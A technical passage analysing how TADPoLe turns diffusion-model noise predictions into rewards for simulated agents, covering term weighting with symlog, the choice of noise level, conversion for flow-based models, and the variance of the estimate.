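| Word order, Flickr30k | 20.0 | 40.5 | 33.2 | 49.3 |

For a fixed photograph, the unconditional error is the same for every caption, so ranking captions by the conditional error gives the same order as ranking them by TADPoLe's reconstruction term. The squared gap outperformed the conditional error on all four tests. Part of the difference may come from how the two scores sample noise, since the conditional-error score comes from a separate research group. Kong and colleagues prefer the squared gap because it varies less between draws.

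This is good evidence for the alignment term on near misses, where all the captions mention the same things. TADPoLe has the opposite task, since it compares varying frames with a fixed prompt, and many of those frames are far from matching it.

Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2024) come closer in *Information Theoretic Text-to-Image Alignment*, where they compare different images for the same prompt. They generated 50 images for each of 700 prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and ranked them by a weighted squared gap computed at each step of generation. They then re-ranked the first, 25th and last images with two established scores. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement was 0.40 with BLIP-VQA, which asks a vision-language model questions about the image, and 0.68 with HPS, which also reflects aesthetic taste. In a survey, 46 people approved of the squared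 gap's top image in 69.1 per cent of cases, compared with 73.5 per cent for BLIP-VQA's and 52.2 per cent for HPS's. However, each image was scored only on the prompt that generated it, so the study did not include anything like a fallen dog scored on the prompt "a dog walking".

Several papers from 2025 use scores closer to the reconstruction term:

- *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) subtracts the error under the right prompt from the error under a slightly altered one, at a middle noise level and with three draws of noise. The paper reports a strong correlation with human preference, but calls it negative and then explains it as if it were positive, so the result is hard to use.
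- *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) takes an alignment score from a bound on the likelihood under a frozen diffusion model, and uses it to correct maps that show which pixels belong to which words.
- *RFMI* (2025) adapts pointwise information to rectified-flow models, which predict a velocity between noise and image instead of the noise. Its formula multiplies the conditional prediction by the gap, so the result can be negative. The method uses the score to select images for further training.
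- *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think* (2025) links a training loss that contrasts right and wrong captions to pointwise information, again on the assumption of an ideal denoiser.

None of these uses involves rewarding an agent. A method that picks the best of 50 finished images can use a score that fails on bad images, because the generator rarely produces them. An agent's reward has to work on bad images, since they are most of what the agent produces at first.

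### The choice of an empty prompt

Both terms compare the full prompt with an empty one. For "a person kneeling", the reward therefore also includes what "a person" contributes, whatever the person is doing. Kong and colleagues describe a conditional version that would separate the contribution of "kneeling" from that of "a person" by giving both predictions the context "a person" and adding "kneeling" to only one.

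They found that the choice matters most for words like "kneeling". For nouns, the information with and without context had a correlation of 0.89 across images. For verbs, adjectives and other abstract words, the correlation was only 0.17, and most of the conditional values were close to zero. The rest of a long caption often already implies such words. TADPoLe's prompts are short, so they contain less such repetition. Luo and colleagues nevertheless list a related limitation, which is that for certain prompts the agent may stand still because the reward depends mainly on the noun.

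### The fallen dog

Luo and colleagues plot their own network's reward against the noise level, once for a single image with two prompts and once for a single prompt with two images. In both plots, the matching pair scores clearly higher at middle noise levels. The plots show the two terms combined, so they support the reward as a whole but do not show how much of the advantage comes from the alignment term.

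In the second piece of evidence, Stable Diffusion denoised a video of the fallen dog and redrew the dog as standing or walking. At a noise level of 700 instead of 500, the model added much more that was not in the original, but it still kept more of the original when the dog was walking. Luo and colleagues conclude that the difference between a frame and its reconstruction can separate good behaviour from bad.

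That difference is the conditional error, which belongs to the reconstruction term. The alignment term for this video also depends on what the network does with an empty prompt, which Luo and colleagues do not show. If it would leave the dog lying on the floor, c and u are far apart, and the alignment term is large for a failed frame. If it would also draw a standing dog, perhaps because most photographs of dogs show them upright, the gap could be small. The first possibility fits the example with two pictures and contradicts the "extra work" argument. Denoising the same frames with an empty prompt would help to decide between the two possibilities.

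### Rewarding alignment alone

An agent rewarded only for the alignment term could stop halfway to kneeling, where the implicit classifier is steepest and going further would reduce its reward. It could also find frames that the prompt would change drastically, such as a body on the floor, and stay there.

Adding the reconstruction term addresses the second problem, because a frame that the prompt distorts gets a negative score. It helps less with the first because, at a single noise level, it also shrinks towards zero when the network can recover a clear match without the prompt. An obvious match can then score below a doubtful one. The noise level therefore has to be high enough that the network cannot fully recover good frames without the prompt.

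Luo and colleagues call the alignment term crucial, but every run in their comparison of weights used both terms, so their results do not show how an agent would behave with only one. A first check, which would not require training, would be to render a humanoid kneeling, half kneeling and lying on the floor, then average each term separately over many draws of noise for each frame. If the alignment term is highest for the kneeling frame, the hypothesis holds for that prompt, regardless of what an ideal denoiser would do.

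## Scaling and weighting the two terms

The alignment term and the reconstruction term can disagree about a frame, and the reward then depends on how TADPoLe combines them. Luo and colleagues use this formula:

r = symlog(w₁ · alignment) + symlog(w₂ · reconstruction)

The weights are w₁ = 2000 and w₂ = 200, and symlog is the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(1 + |x|)

where sign(x) is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one.

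### Why the weights are so large

The raw terms are very small numbers. Suppose a frame has an alignment of 0.0004 and a reconstruction of 0.001 (both values are made up). Its reward is then:

- alignment part: 2000 × 0.0004 = 0.8, and ln(1 + 0.8) = 0.59
- reconstruction part: 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, and ln(1 + 0.2) = 0.18
- reward: 0.59 + 0.18 = 0.77

Without the weights, the reward would be 0.0014, about 550 times smaller. The overall size of the reward affects TD-MPC because its settings are fixed, although it would not affect an ideal learner. TD-MPC sums its losses with a coefficient of 0.5 for predicting the reward and 2 for predicting the next code. A reward 550 times smaller would make the reward predictor's squared errors about 300,000 times smaller, so the encoder that these losses share would learn almost nothing about the reward. In Meta-World, a reward of 0.0014 would also be negligible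 compared with the sparse success signal.

Luo and colleagues therefore chose weights that keep the reward roughly between 0 and 1 at any step. This limits the overall size of the weights but doesn't determine their ratio. They chose the ratio using a small set of training runs.

### What symlog does to the reward

Symlog comes from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), which presents the reinforcement learning agent DreamerV3. DreamerV3 has to work in environments whose rewards differ greatly in size, and a network trained on squared error can become unstable when its targets are large. Symlog compresses large values and leaves values near zero almost unchanged. Unlike an ordinary logarithm, it is defined for negative numbers, which it compresses in the same way as positive ones. TADPoLe needs this because the reconstruction term is often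 negative. If that term were −0.001 in the example above, the reward would be 0.59 − 0.18 = 0.41.

DreamerV3 uses symlog differently from TADPoLe. Its networks learn to predict the compressed value, and the agent converts each prediction back with the inverse function, symexp(x) = sign(x) · (exp(|x|) − 1). *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) does the same for the value estimates of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. In both cases the agent is still trained to maximize the original rewards. TADPoLe compresses the reward terms and never converts them back, so symlog changes the objective the agent is trained on.

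The main change is that steady, moderate scores produce more reward than rare high ones with the same total. Without the reconstruction term, ten frames with an alignment of 0.0004 each give a total reward of 5.9. If one frame has an alignment of 0.004 and the other nine have zero, the total alignment is the same, but the total reward is only 2.2. This suits tasks where the agent should hold a pose, and it limits the effect of a single unusually high score. It also somewhat lowers the average reward when the alignment score is noisy.

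### Ten to one in weight, but not in influence

Because the weights sit inside symlog, each of them also determines how soon the compression sets in. The effect of a small increase in either term is the slope of the reward:

- for alignment: w₁ / (1 + w₁ · alignment)
- for reconstruction: w₂ / (1 + w₂ · |reconstruction|)

The alignment slope falls to half its starting value at an alignment of 0.0005. The reconstruction slope does so only at 0.005. The table shows what this does to the balance between the terms:

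| Alignment | Reconstruction | Alignment slope | Reconstruction slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.0004 | 0.001 | 1,111 | 167 | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 667 | 167 | 4.0 |
| 0.004 | 0.001 | 222 | 167 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 95 | 167 | 0.6 |

The ratio is 10 only when both terms are close to zero, and in the worked example it is below 7. In the last row, the agent gains more from a small improvement in reconstruction than from an equal improvement in alignment. But the last two rows give rewards above 2, well outside the range Luo and colleagues aimed for, so alignment should keep the larger influence on most frames.

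The 10:1 ratio holds exactly only where the two weighted terms cancel and the reward is zero, because symlog does not move that point. A negative reconstruction term therefore has to be more than ten times as large as the alignment term, before weighting, to make the reward negative.

This matters for frames on which the prompt misleads the network. The earlier example with two numbers included one frame on which the prompt helped and another on which it pulled the prediction in the wrong direction. Dividing the terms by 1,000, to bring them closer to the size of real ones, gives these rewards:

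| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Prompt helps | Prompt misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 2000, 200 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 2000, 2000 | 0.36 | −0.46 |

The reconstruction term corrects the ranking when the two weights are equal, but it is too weak to do so with the published weights, and the misleading frame receives more than twice the reward of the other. If real frames followed this pattern, an agent would do better with a larger w₂.

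### Five settings of the weights

Luo and colleagues tried five pairs of weights on two Humanoid tasks, standing and walking. Each score is the total ground-truth reward over a 300-step run. For comparison, agents trained directly on the ground-truth reward score about 288 for standing and 275 for walking.

| w₁ (alignment) | w₂ (reconstruction) | Standing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 200 | 262.2 | 226.3 |
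| 2000 | 1000 | 195.9 | 152.3 |
| 1000 | 2000 | 240.1 | 121.2 |
| 2000 | 2000 | 218.2 | 90.2 |
| 200 | 2000 | 249.8 | 2.7 |

The humanoid learns to stand with every pair of weights. Its lowest standing score, 196, is about two thirds of the score with the ground-truth reward. Walking depends far more on the weights, with scores from 2.7 to 226. When reconstruction has ten times the weight of alignment, the agent stands well but does not walk.

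The published pair of weights ranks first on both tasks, even though it is the only one of the five that would give a positive reward to the misleading frame in the example above. So the theoretical danger of weighting reconstruction too little did not appear with these two prompts. With w₁ at 2000, walking got steadily worse as w₂ rose, which supports Luo and colleagues' view that the alignment term is crucial, at least for walking.

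The rest of the table is less orderly. With w₂ at 2000, raising w₁ from 200 to 1000 improved walking a lot, but raising it to 2000 made walking worse. Standing got slightly worse with each increase. Luo and colleagues do not give the number of seeds or the spread for these scores. The spread is probably large, because walking with the published weights averaged 146 over five seeds in their main experiment, with a standard deviation of 48. With a spread that large, the differences between 90, 121 and 152 could easily be due to chance, though the score of 2.7 is harder to explain that way.

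The gap between 226 and 146 for the same weights is also a reason for caution. The best of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so a new set of runs tends to score lower.

In the main experiments, Luo and colleagues use Stable Diffusion for standing and a video model for walking. If they did the same here, the two columns compare different diffusion models as well as different behaviours, and part of the sensitivity could come from the video model rather than the difficulty of the task.

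### Symlog against other ways of scaling

The weights are only one part of the scaling. Symlog is another, and there are several alternatives to it:

- direct scaling, which multiplies the terms by constants and does not compress them;
- symexp, which stretches large values instead of compressing them;
- min-max scaling, which maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1;
- standardisation, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation.

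Symlog reduces a weighted alignment of 0.8 to 0.59, direct scaling leaves it at 0.8, and symexp raises it to 1.23. For an unusually high value of 3, the results are 1.4, 3 and 19, so under symexp a few extreme frames can outweigh everything else in a run. Min-max scaling and standardisation have a different weakness, because their results depend on which frames supply the minimum, maximum or average. An agent that starts on the floor and ends on its feet produces very different frames during training.

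### What "zero-shot" covers

Luo and colleagues describe the behaviours as learned zero-shot, meaning without ground-truth rewards or expert demonstrations. This is accurate for a single training run on the Humanoid or the Dog, where the agent receives only the diffusion reward and a new behaviour requires only a new prompt. The example commands from brown-palm specify the task, prompt, seed and noise level, but do not change the weights.

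The weights, however, come from ground-truth scores. Luo and colleagues state that they fixed w₁ and w₂ based on performance in Humanoid standing and walking. They report numerical results for only these two Humanoid tasks, so those results are not an independent test of the weights. The weights were already fixed for the other Humanoid poses, the Dog tasks and the Meta-World tasks, so these do test them independently.

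Choosing two numbers from five pairs arguably leaves little room for fitting the method to its test. Luo and colleagues reason that the weights should carry over between environments because the same frozen model scores all of them. This reasoning doesn't cover the video version, which uses the same weights with a different diffusion model whose raw terms may differ in size.

The table of weights also shows how much the ground-truth scores helped in choosing the weights. The pair 200 and 2000 has the second-best score for standing and the worst for walking. A user who could measure only standing might have accepted it and ended up with a humanoid that never learned to walk. Kneeling and the splits have no ground-truth reward, so nobody can run the same check for them. A person would have to watch the trained agent after two million steps of training for each setting.

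Luo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Solving New Tasks by Adapting Internet Video Knowledge*, a follow-up study of video models, choose settings in a way that takes less compute because no agent has to be trained during the search. They compute the rewards for one video of an expert performing a task and one of a poor attempt, then look for settings under which the expert scores higher. They choose the noise level, context window and stride this way. They keep the formula with w₁ and w₂ but do not report the values, so it is unclear whether they changed them.

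The same procedure could in principle choose the weights without a ground-truth reward, but it needs an expert video from the environment, which a zero-shot method is supposed to do without. The study reports that settings found this way can be reused for new prompts in the same environment, so the procedure needs to be run only once per environment rather than for each behaviour.

### No weights for single words

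Both weights apply to the whole prompt. In "a person walking", a user cannot make "walking" count for more than "person", because the network combines all the words before it produces a prediction. Luo and colleagues list this difficulty alongside the risk that the noun dominates the reward and the agent stays still.

Symlog can make this worse. Suppose that any upright humanoid has an alignment of 0.0003 with "a person walking" because it looks like a person, and that a walking pose adds another 0.0001. The reward from alignment is 0.47 for standing still and 0.59 for walking, a gain of 0.12. Starting from zero, the same 0.0001 would have added 0.18, because symlog is steepest near zero. An agent that stands still therefore already gets 80 per cent of the reward for walking. Raising w₁ does not help, because it also increases the noun's contribution and compresses the total more strongly.

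The problem does not affect every prompt. Luo and colleagues trained one humanoid to stand "with hands above head" and another to stand "with hands on hips", and the two learned visibly different poses. The prompts share a noun and a verb, so the remaining words must have influenced the reward. Replacing the empty prompt with "a person", similar to the conditional measure of Kong and colleagues, would remove much of the noun's contribution before symlog compresses it. Luo and colleagues leave finer control over prompt words to future work.

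## Choosing the noise level

The noise level changes the two terms in the reward but not the weights that multiply them. With the same frame and prompt, both terms can be close to zero at one noise level and clearly nonzero at another. The choice of t_noise therefore limits how much the reward can depend on what the frame shows.

### Too little noise and too much

With very little noise, the frame is still plainly visible in the noisy latent. The network can separate noise from image without the prompt, so c and u are both close to the source noise e, and the two terms are small.

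Very heavy noise leaves almost nothing of the frame. Luo and colleagues argue that the network then fills in general structure whatever the text, so c and u are similar again. A demonstration with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a newer image model, differs somewhat. In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) added noise to a generated image of a parking meter and a teddy bear, then had the model denoise it with either a correct or an incorrect caption. On a noise scale from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), the two results were nearly identical at 0.1. At 0.96, the model followed the caption strongly but painted over the original image. It made changes that fitted the caption and also kept the original structure only between about 0.73 and 0.93.

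The two accounts are compatible. The earlier formula for the estimate of the clean latent gives

alignment = ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ) · ‖estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt‖²

At high noise the two estimates can be very different, because the prompt largely determines what the network draws. But the factor multiplying their difference is then tiny, so the noise predictions c and u are still close. At low noise the factor is large, but the two estimates nearly coincide. The difference between c and u can therefore be largest at intermediate noise levels.

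Even without the factor, high noise would not suit an agent. The remaining difference between the estimates hardly depends on the frame, so every pose would receive about the same reward.

### The range for single images

Luo and colleagues drew t_noise uniformly between 400 and 500 for the image version. They chose this range from their two plots of reward against noise level, in which matching pairs receive much higher rewards than mismatched pairs in the middle of the scale but similar rewards at both ends. Luo and colleagues used the same range for the Humanoid and Dog poses and for Meta-World, although Meta-World's robot arms look quite unlike Stable Diffusion's training images.

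Two plots are weak evidence for a setting that everything else depends on. The agents did learn with this range, but Luo and colleagues report no training runs with a different one, so a nearby range might work better. The plots also compare only a match with a clear mismatch, but late in training an agent has to distinguish a good kneeling pose from a slightly worse one, and the best noise level for that could be different.

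### How much of the frame is left

A noise level is only an index into a model's noise schedule, so 500 can mean different amounts of noise in different models. To find the actual amount, one multiplies together what each corruption step leaves over:

ᾱ = (1 − β₁) · (1 − β₂) · … · (1 − βₖ), with k = t_noise

Here β is the variance of the noise added at each step. If the latent has a variance of 1, ᾱ is the signal fraction, the share of the noisy latent's variance that comes from the frame.

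In Stable Diffusion's usual configuration, β rises from 0.00085 to 0.012, and its square root increases in equal steps. The table gives the results, with a plain linear schedule between the same two values for comparison:

| Noise level | Signal fraction, usual schedule | Multiplier on the image | Multiplier on the noise | Signal fraction, linear schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
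| 500 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| 600 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 700 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Under Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, image and noise are equally strong at about level 355. TADPoLe uses only higher levels, so it always scores frames that contain more noise than image. The original schedule of Ho and colleagues adds noise faster, and its signal fraction falls to 0.08 by level 500, compared with level 700 for Stable Diffusion.

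The last column matters for Video-TADPoLe because its video model, AnimateDiff, is often run with the linear schedule, although Luo and colleagues do not report which schedule they used. In their 2025 adaptation study, they list a linear schedule for a small video model trained on footage from the simulator, and some of their methods add this model's noise predictions to AnimateDiff's. Adding them makes sense only if both models were trained for the same amount of noise in a frame, which suggests that AnimateDiff used a linear schedule too.

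The study gives the small model's starting value as 0.0085, which is ten times the usual value and probably a misprint. If it were correct, the signal fraction would be 0.003 at level 600, the level the study used when this model alone supplied the walking rewards.

### More noise for video

For walking, Luo and colleagues draw the noise level between 500 and 600. They found that the video version works better with more noise than the image version, though they give no scores for other ranges. If AnimateDiff ran on the linear schedule, the increase in noise was larger than the difference in levels, because levels 500 to 600 would have a signal fraction of 0.16 to 0.08, which Stable Diffusion reaches at levels 600 to 700.

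They attribute this to information shared between neighbouring frames. Each frame in the context window gets its own source noise, so a detail hidden in one frame may be visible in the next. The network can then recover the frames by comparing them, without relying on the prompt or on what it has learned about motion. Adding more noise makes it harder to recover the frames this way.

A rough calculation supports the idea. The signal-to-noise ratio of a single frame is ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ), which under Stable Diffusion's usual schedule is 0.38 at level 500 and 0.19 at level 600. If a window holds two frames with identical content and independent noise, averaging them halves the noise variance and doubles the ratio. Two such frames at level 600 therefore reveal as much as one frame at level 500. Four at level 700 give about the same result. The frames of a walking agent are not identical, so the real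 gain is smaller.

Luo and colleagues also compared reconstructions of the dog videos at noise level 700. AnimateDiff's reconstructions stayed closer to the original footage than Stable Diffusion's did, as one would expect if AnimateDiff combines information across frames. Its training on video could also have contributed by helping it keep the dog's pose and texture consistent.

The 2025 study used levels between 500 and 700. For walking, they depended on how Luo and colleagues had adapted the video model to the simulator:

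| Video model | Humanoid walking | Dog walking |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained only on simulator footage | 600 | 600 |
| Direct finetuning | 700 | 700 |
| Subject customization | 500 | 600 |
| Probabilistic adaptation | 700 | 700 |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | 600 | 500 |

The dog needed a lower noise level than the humanoid with inverse probabilistic adaptation but a higher one with subject customization. The best level seems to depend on the combination of model and environment, or the search for it may be imprecise.

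For Meta-World, the study used a noise level of 700 throughout. Luo and colleagues remark that a frame at this level may look almost the same as pure noise to a person. To check that an adapted model could still use such frames, they had one denoise a corrupted video with the prompt "a robot arm pushing a button". It drew a button, although the videos used to adapt it contained no buttons. Because the prompt mentions a button, the result does not show how much of the drawing came from the frames. Denoising the same frames with a prompt about a drawer would help separate the influence of the prompt from that of the frames.

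### Policy discrimination

In their 2025 study, Luo and colleagues choose the noise level, context window and stride by comparing the rewards for an expert video and a poor one (see the previous section), a procedure they call policy discrimination. They add videos of intermediate quality if there are any. None of the videos needs a record of the actions taken. The search runs on the adapted video model, so they have to repeat it for each adaptation method. They do not specify how large the gap in rewards should be or how to choose among several combinations that pass.

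With only two videos, a combination whose rewards had nothing to do with quality would still put the expert first half the time, and a search over dozens of combinations would turn up many that pass by luck. Adding intermediate videos makes the test much stricter, because the chance of ranking four videos correctly by luck is 1 in 24, and for five it is 1 in 120. Intermediate videos would also show whether the reward rises steadily as behaviour improves, which an agent needs to learn from it.

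### Models that predict velocity

TADPoLe's formulas assume that the network predicts the source noise. Many newer models, including Stable Diffusion 3, are flow-based and predict a velocity instead. A flow-based model mixes the latent z and the noise e in a straight line:

noisy latent = (1 − s) · z + s · e

The number s runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the velocity is e − z, the direction from the image to the noise. A velocity prediction v can be turned into a noise prediction:

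noise prediction = noisy latent + (1 − s) · v

Putting in the true velocity, e − z, returns exactly e. Both predictions start from the same noisy latent, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With v_c and v_u for the velocities predicted with and without the prompt,

c − u = (1 − s) · (v_c − v_u)

The alignment term is therefore (1 − s)² times the squared velocity gap, and the same factor applies to the reconstruction term. In *Tiled Prompts*, a paper on enlarging images and videos, Kim, Park and Ye (2026) derive a general version of this conversion, in which the velocity gap equals the noise gap divided by the multiplier on the image. This also covers diffusion models that keep the older kind of schedule but predict velocity. Their multiplier is √ᾱ, so the alignment term is ᾱ times the squared velocity gap.

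Skipping the conversion would make the rewards too large, especially at high noise. The squared velocity gap is 4 times the alignment term at s = 0.5 and 100 times at s = 0.9, so the published weights would no longer keep the reward between 0 and 1.

The noise level must also be converted. Two models receive equally noisy frames when the ratio of image to noise is the same, which means (1 − s)/s = √(ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)). Levels 400 to 500 in Stable Diffusion therefore correspond to s between 0.54 and 0.62. The useful window that Jeong and colleagues found for the parking meter and the teddy bear starts at 0.73, or about level 650. This suggests that TADPoLe's 400 to 500 may be too low for this newer model, even after conversion, though one picture is not enough to set a range.

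### Evidence from image classification

Researchers who use diffusion models to classify images have studied the noise level more systematically. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to a picture, has the model predict the noise with a prompt for each possible label, and chooses the label with the lowest average error. In a test on photographs of cat and dog breeds that used only one noise level per label, accuracy was highest near level 500 and lower towards both ends, which agrees well with TADPoLe's choice.

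When Li and colleagues made more predictions per picture, however, spreading them evenly over the whole range of noise levels worked better than repeating level 500 or staying close to it. They suspect that using only a few levels biases the estimate of the picture's likelihood. TADPoLe makes one pair of predictions per frame, so a middle level is a sensible choice. Over a whole training run, though, its reward predictor averages over many similar frames, all scored at noise levels in the same narrow band. A wider band might therefore give a better average, but with more variation from frame to frame.

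The best noise levels also depend on the model. Jeong and colleagues measured classification accuracy one level at a time on images generated by other models. Stable Diffusion 2.0 classified some images correctly at every level, but Stable Diffusion 3 Medium classified none correctly at more than half of the levels when the images came from Stable Diffusion 2.0.

Jeong and colleagues then learned a weight for each noise level from 5 per cent of the data in each test. For Stable Diffusion 3, this raised accuracy from 63 to 98 per cent on a test of matching attributes to objects, and from 30 to 42 per cent on a test of spatial relations. The gains for this model were larger when the test images looked less like the images it generates. Versions 1.5 and 2.0 gained little, and Jeong and colleagues think equal weights were already close to the best for those versions.

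This may explain why TADPoLe could do well with a noise range chosen from two plots. It uses Stable Diffusion 2.1, and AnimateDiff is built on version 1.5. A simulator's frames look different from the images a diffusion model generates, so if version 3 replaced either model, the noise level would probably need to be chosen much more carefully.

Researchers have not agreed on a general rule for weighting noise levels. One suggestion is to sample levels in the same proportions as in training. *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores* (2025) reports that this is necessary for models trained with an uneven distribution of levels.

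Jeong and colleagues found the opposite for Stable Diffusion 3, which was trained mostly on middle noise levels but classified better when all levels had equal weight. Other classifiers use a fixed formula that gives the most weight to almost clean images. The weight halfway up the noise scale is about 1/33 of the weight at the bottom.

*Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (Ramachandran, Lal and Sra, 2025) gives each class its own window of noise levels. The method adds increasing noise to sample images from every class and compares the classes' covariance matrices, which record how pixel or latent values vary together. Two classes have merged when the largest eigenvalues of their matrices, which measure variation in the strongest direction, are almost equal. The window for a class ends at the noise level where it first merges with any other class,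 because beyond that level the noisy images of the two classes can't be told apart reliably. Within the window, each level is weighted in inverse proportion to its signal-to-noise ratio, so noisier levels count more.

With Stable Diffusion on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the steps added up as follows:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Equal weights over the whole scale | 54.96 |
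| Equal weights within each class's window | 57.91 |
| More weight on noisier levels within the window | 64.17 |
| The same, without the first 20 levels | 65.28 |

Most of the gain came from the weighting, which suggests that the most informative levels lie shortly before the classes merge.

The merging rule also implies that fine distinctions disappear first as noise increases. Noise shrinks the difference between two eigenvalues in proportion to ᾱ, and Ramachandran and colleagues count two classes as merged when the difference falls below 1/400 of the largest eigenvalue in the clean data. Classes that start with a difference of 5 per cent of that value merge at a signal fraction of 0.05, or about level 765 in Stable Diffusion. Those that start with a difference of 1 per cent merge at 0.25, or about level 520. Distinguishing "hands on hips" from "hands above head" should therefore need a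 lower noise level than distinguishing standing from lying down, but TADPoLe uses one range for all poses. Finding the windows requires no predictions from the network, but it does require sample images of each class, which may not exist for a new pose.

Another drawback of high noise levels is that more of the error can fall on other objects than on the one the prompt is about. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, examined where in a picture the errors of Stable Diffusion 2 occur. They used a picture of an orange carrot next to a purple aubergine, with a prompt about the carrot's colour. From about level 600 upwards, more of the error fell on the aubergine than on the carrot, and the imbalance grew towards level 800. The imbalance reversed when the vegetables had unusual colours. This could matter in Meta-World, where the 2025 study used level 700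 and one prompt is about pushing a white cup towards a coffee machine.

Fathi and colleagues also found that the classifier depends heavily on backgrounds. Its accuracy fell from 91.4 per cent to 76.8 per cent when they changed the background's colours and to 72.4 per cent when they changed its texture. More of the error came from the background than from the object at every noise level, and tests on cut-out objects suggested that the dependence grows with noise. Scenery that stays the same in every frame can make the agent's body matter less to the reward, particularly at the higher noise levels used for video, although it cannot by itself make one pose score higher than another.

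## Variance of the estimate

Because TADPoLe draws new noise for every frame, each reward is only an estimate. Ideally, the score would be the average over all possible draws:

ideal score = E[x]

Here x is the frame's score from one draw, and E is the average over the source noise and the noise levels in the chosen range. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the usual substitute is a Monte Carlo estimate, the mean score from K random draws. TADPoLe uses K = 1 for each frame.

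### Source noise and noise level

The variance of the score is its average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The variance splits exactly into two parts:

Var(x) = E[Var(x | level)] + Var(E[x | level])

The variance of the estimate has two parts. The first comes from the source noise and is the variance at a fixed noise level, averaged over the levels. The second comes from the noise level, because the mean score differs between levels.

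Suppose a frame's mean score falls linearly from 0.6 at level 400 to 0.4 at level 500, and the source noise adds a standard deviation of 0.2 at every level (all three values are made up). The variance from the source noise is 0.2² = 0.04. The mean score is spread evenly over a range of width 0.2, so the variance from the level is 0.2²/12 ≈ 0.0033. The total variance is 0.0433, which gives a standard deviation of 0.21 around a mean of 0.5.

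Averaging K independent draws divides the variance by K and the standard deviation by √K. Four draws would reduce the standard deviation from 0.21 to 0.10, and 16 would reduce it to 0.05. Using the same evenly spaced noise levels for every frame would remove the variance that comes from the choice of level, but that is only 8 per cent of the total here.

Luo and colleagues do not report how much the score of a single frame varies. In the earlier example with two pictures, the alignment term for the kneeling picture has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.80. But a latent in that example is a single number, while a real one can have 16,384 entries. If the entries varied independently, averaging them would divide the standard deviation by 128. The real reduction is probably smaller, because one draw of noise can obscure a whole arm and change many entries together. Scoring one frame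 a few hundred times would give an estimate of the variance, and repeating this at a fixed noise level would show how much of it comes from the choice of level and how much from the draw of noise.

The alignment term equals ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ) times the squared distance between the two estimates of the clean latent. The factor ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ) is about twice as large at noise level 400 as at level 500. If the distance stayed the same, variation in the noise level alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 19 per cent of the mean. The two estimates probably move apart as noise increases, which would make the contribution of the noise level smaller.

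*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Rojas, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in models that generate text by filling in masked words. Estimating the likelihood of a text with such a model requires randomly choosing what share of the words to mask and which ones. On 1,000 prompts, most of the variance came from the share, which plays the role of the noise level. The paper therefore replaces the random shares with a few fixed ones, and two or three give most of the benefit. These shares cover the whole range from no masking to full masking, whereas TADPoLe uses a tenth of the noise scale, so the level may matter much less for TADPoLe.

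### What shared noise cancels

TADPoLe makes both predictions, c and u, from the same noisy latent, which is essential for the alignment term. If c and u came from separate source noise, each would be close to its own noise, and the mean squared difference between them would be nearly 2. The published weights suggest that the actual alignment term is usually below 0.001, so the difference between the two noises would be far larger than the effect of the prompt.

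The reconstruction term benefits too. It equals the alignment term plus 2⟨c − u, e − c⟩, by the identity given earlier. The conditional error e − c may be large and may vary a lot from draw to draw. Much of it has nothing to do with the prompt, because no description covers details such as the exact look of each blade of grass. The squared length of this error cancels in the subtraction, so the error remains only in its inner product with c − u, and c − u is small when the prompt changes the prediction little.

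Statisticians use the same idea when they test two treatments on the same patients. If two errors have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

The variance is 2σ² when the noise is independent (ρ = 0) and 100 times smaller when ρ = 0.99. One pair of predictions with that correlation is therefore as informative as 100 pairs with independent noise.

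In 2023, Li and colleagues used diffusion models to classify images and found that even thousands of samples drawn separately for each label did not estimate the errors precisely enough to distinguish classes reliably. They then used the same noise levels and source noise for every label. In one test, they scored a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog with the right breed name and with "Samoyed dog", using four draws of source noise. The error for a single prompt varied widely between draws, but the difference in error between the two prompts was much more consistent.

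In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Clark and Jaini (2023) tested Google's Imagen on small photographs in 100 categories. Shared noise reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of roughly 100, as expected from a correlation of about 0.99. Dropping unlikely labels early reduced it by another factor of 8 to 10, for a total reduction of up to 1,000 times. The classifier still typically needed tens of scores per label. Li and colleagues used 250 per label for the last five candidates when identifying cat and dog breeds.

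For a third classifier, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, first released in 2023, that one draw of source noise per noise level was enough if they covered all levels. The final score therefore still averages over many draws. Taking more draws at each level did not improve the results, and neither did using the same noise for all classes.

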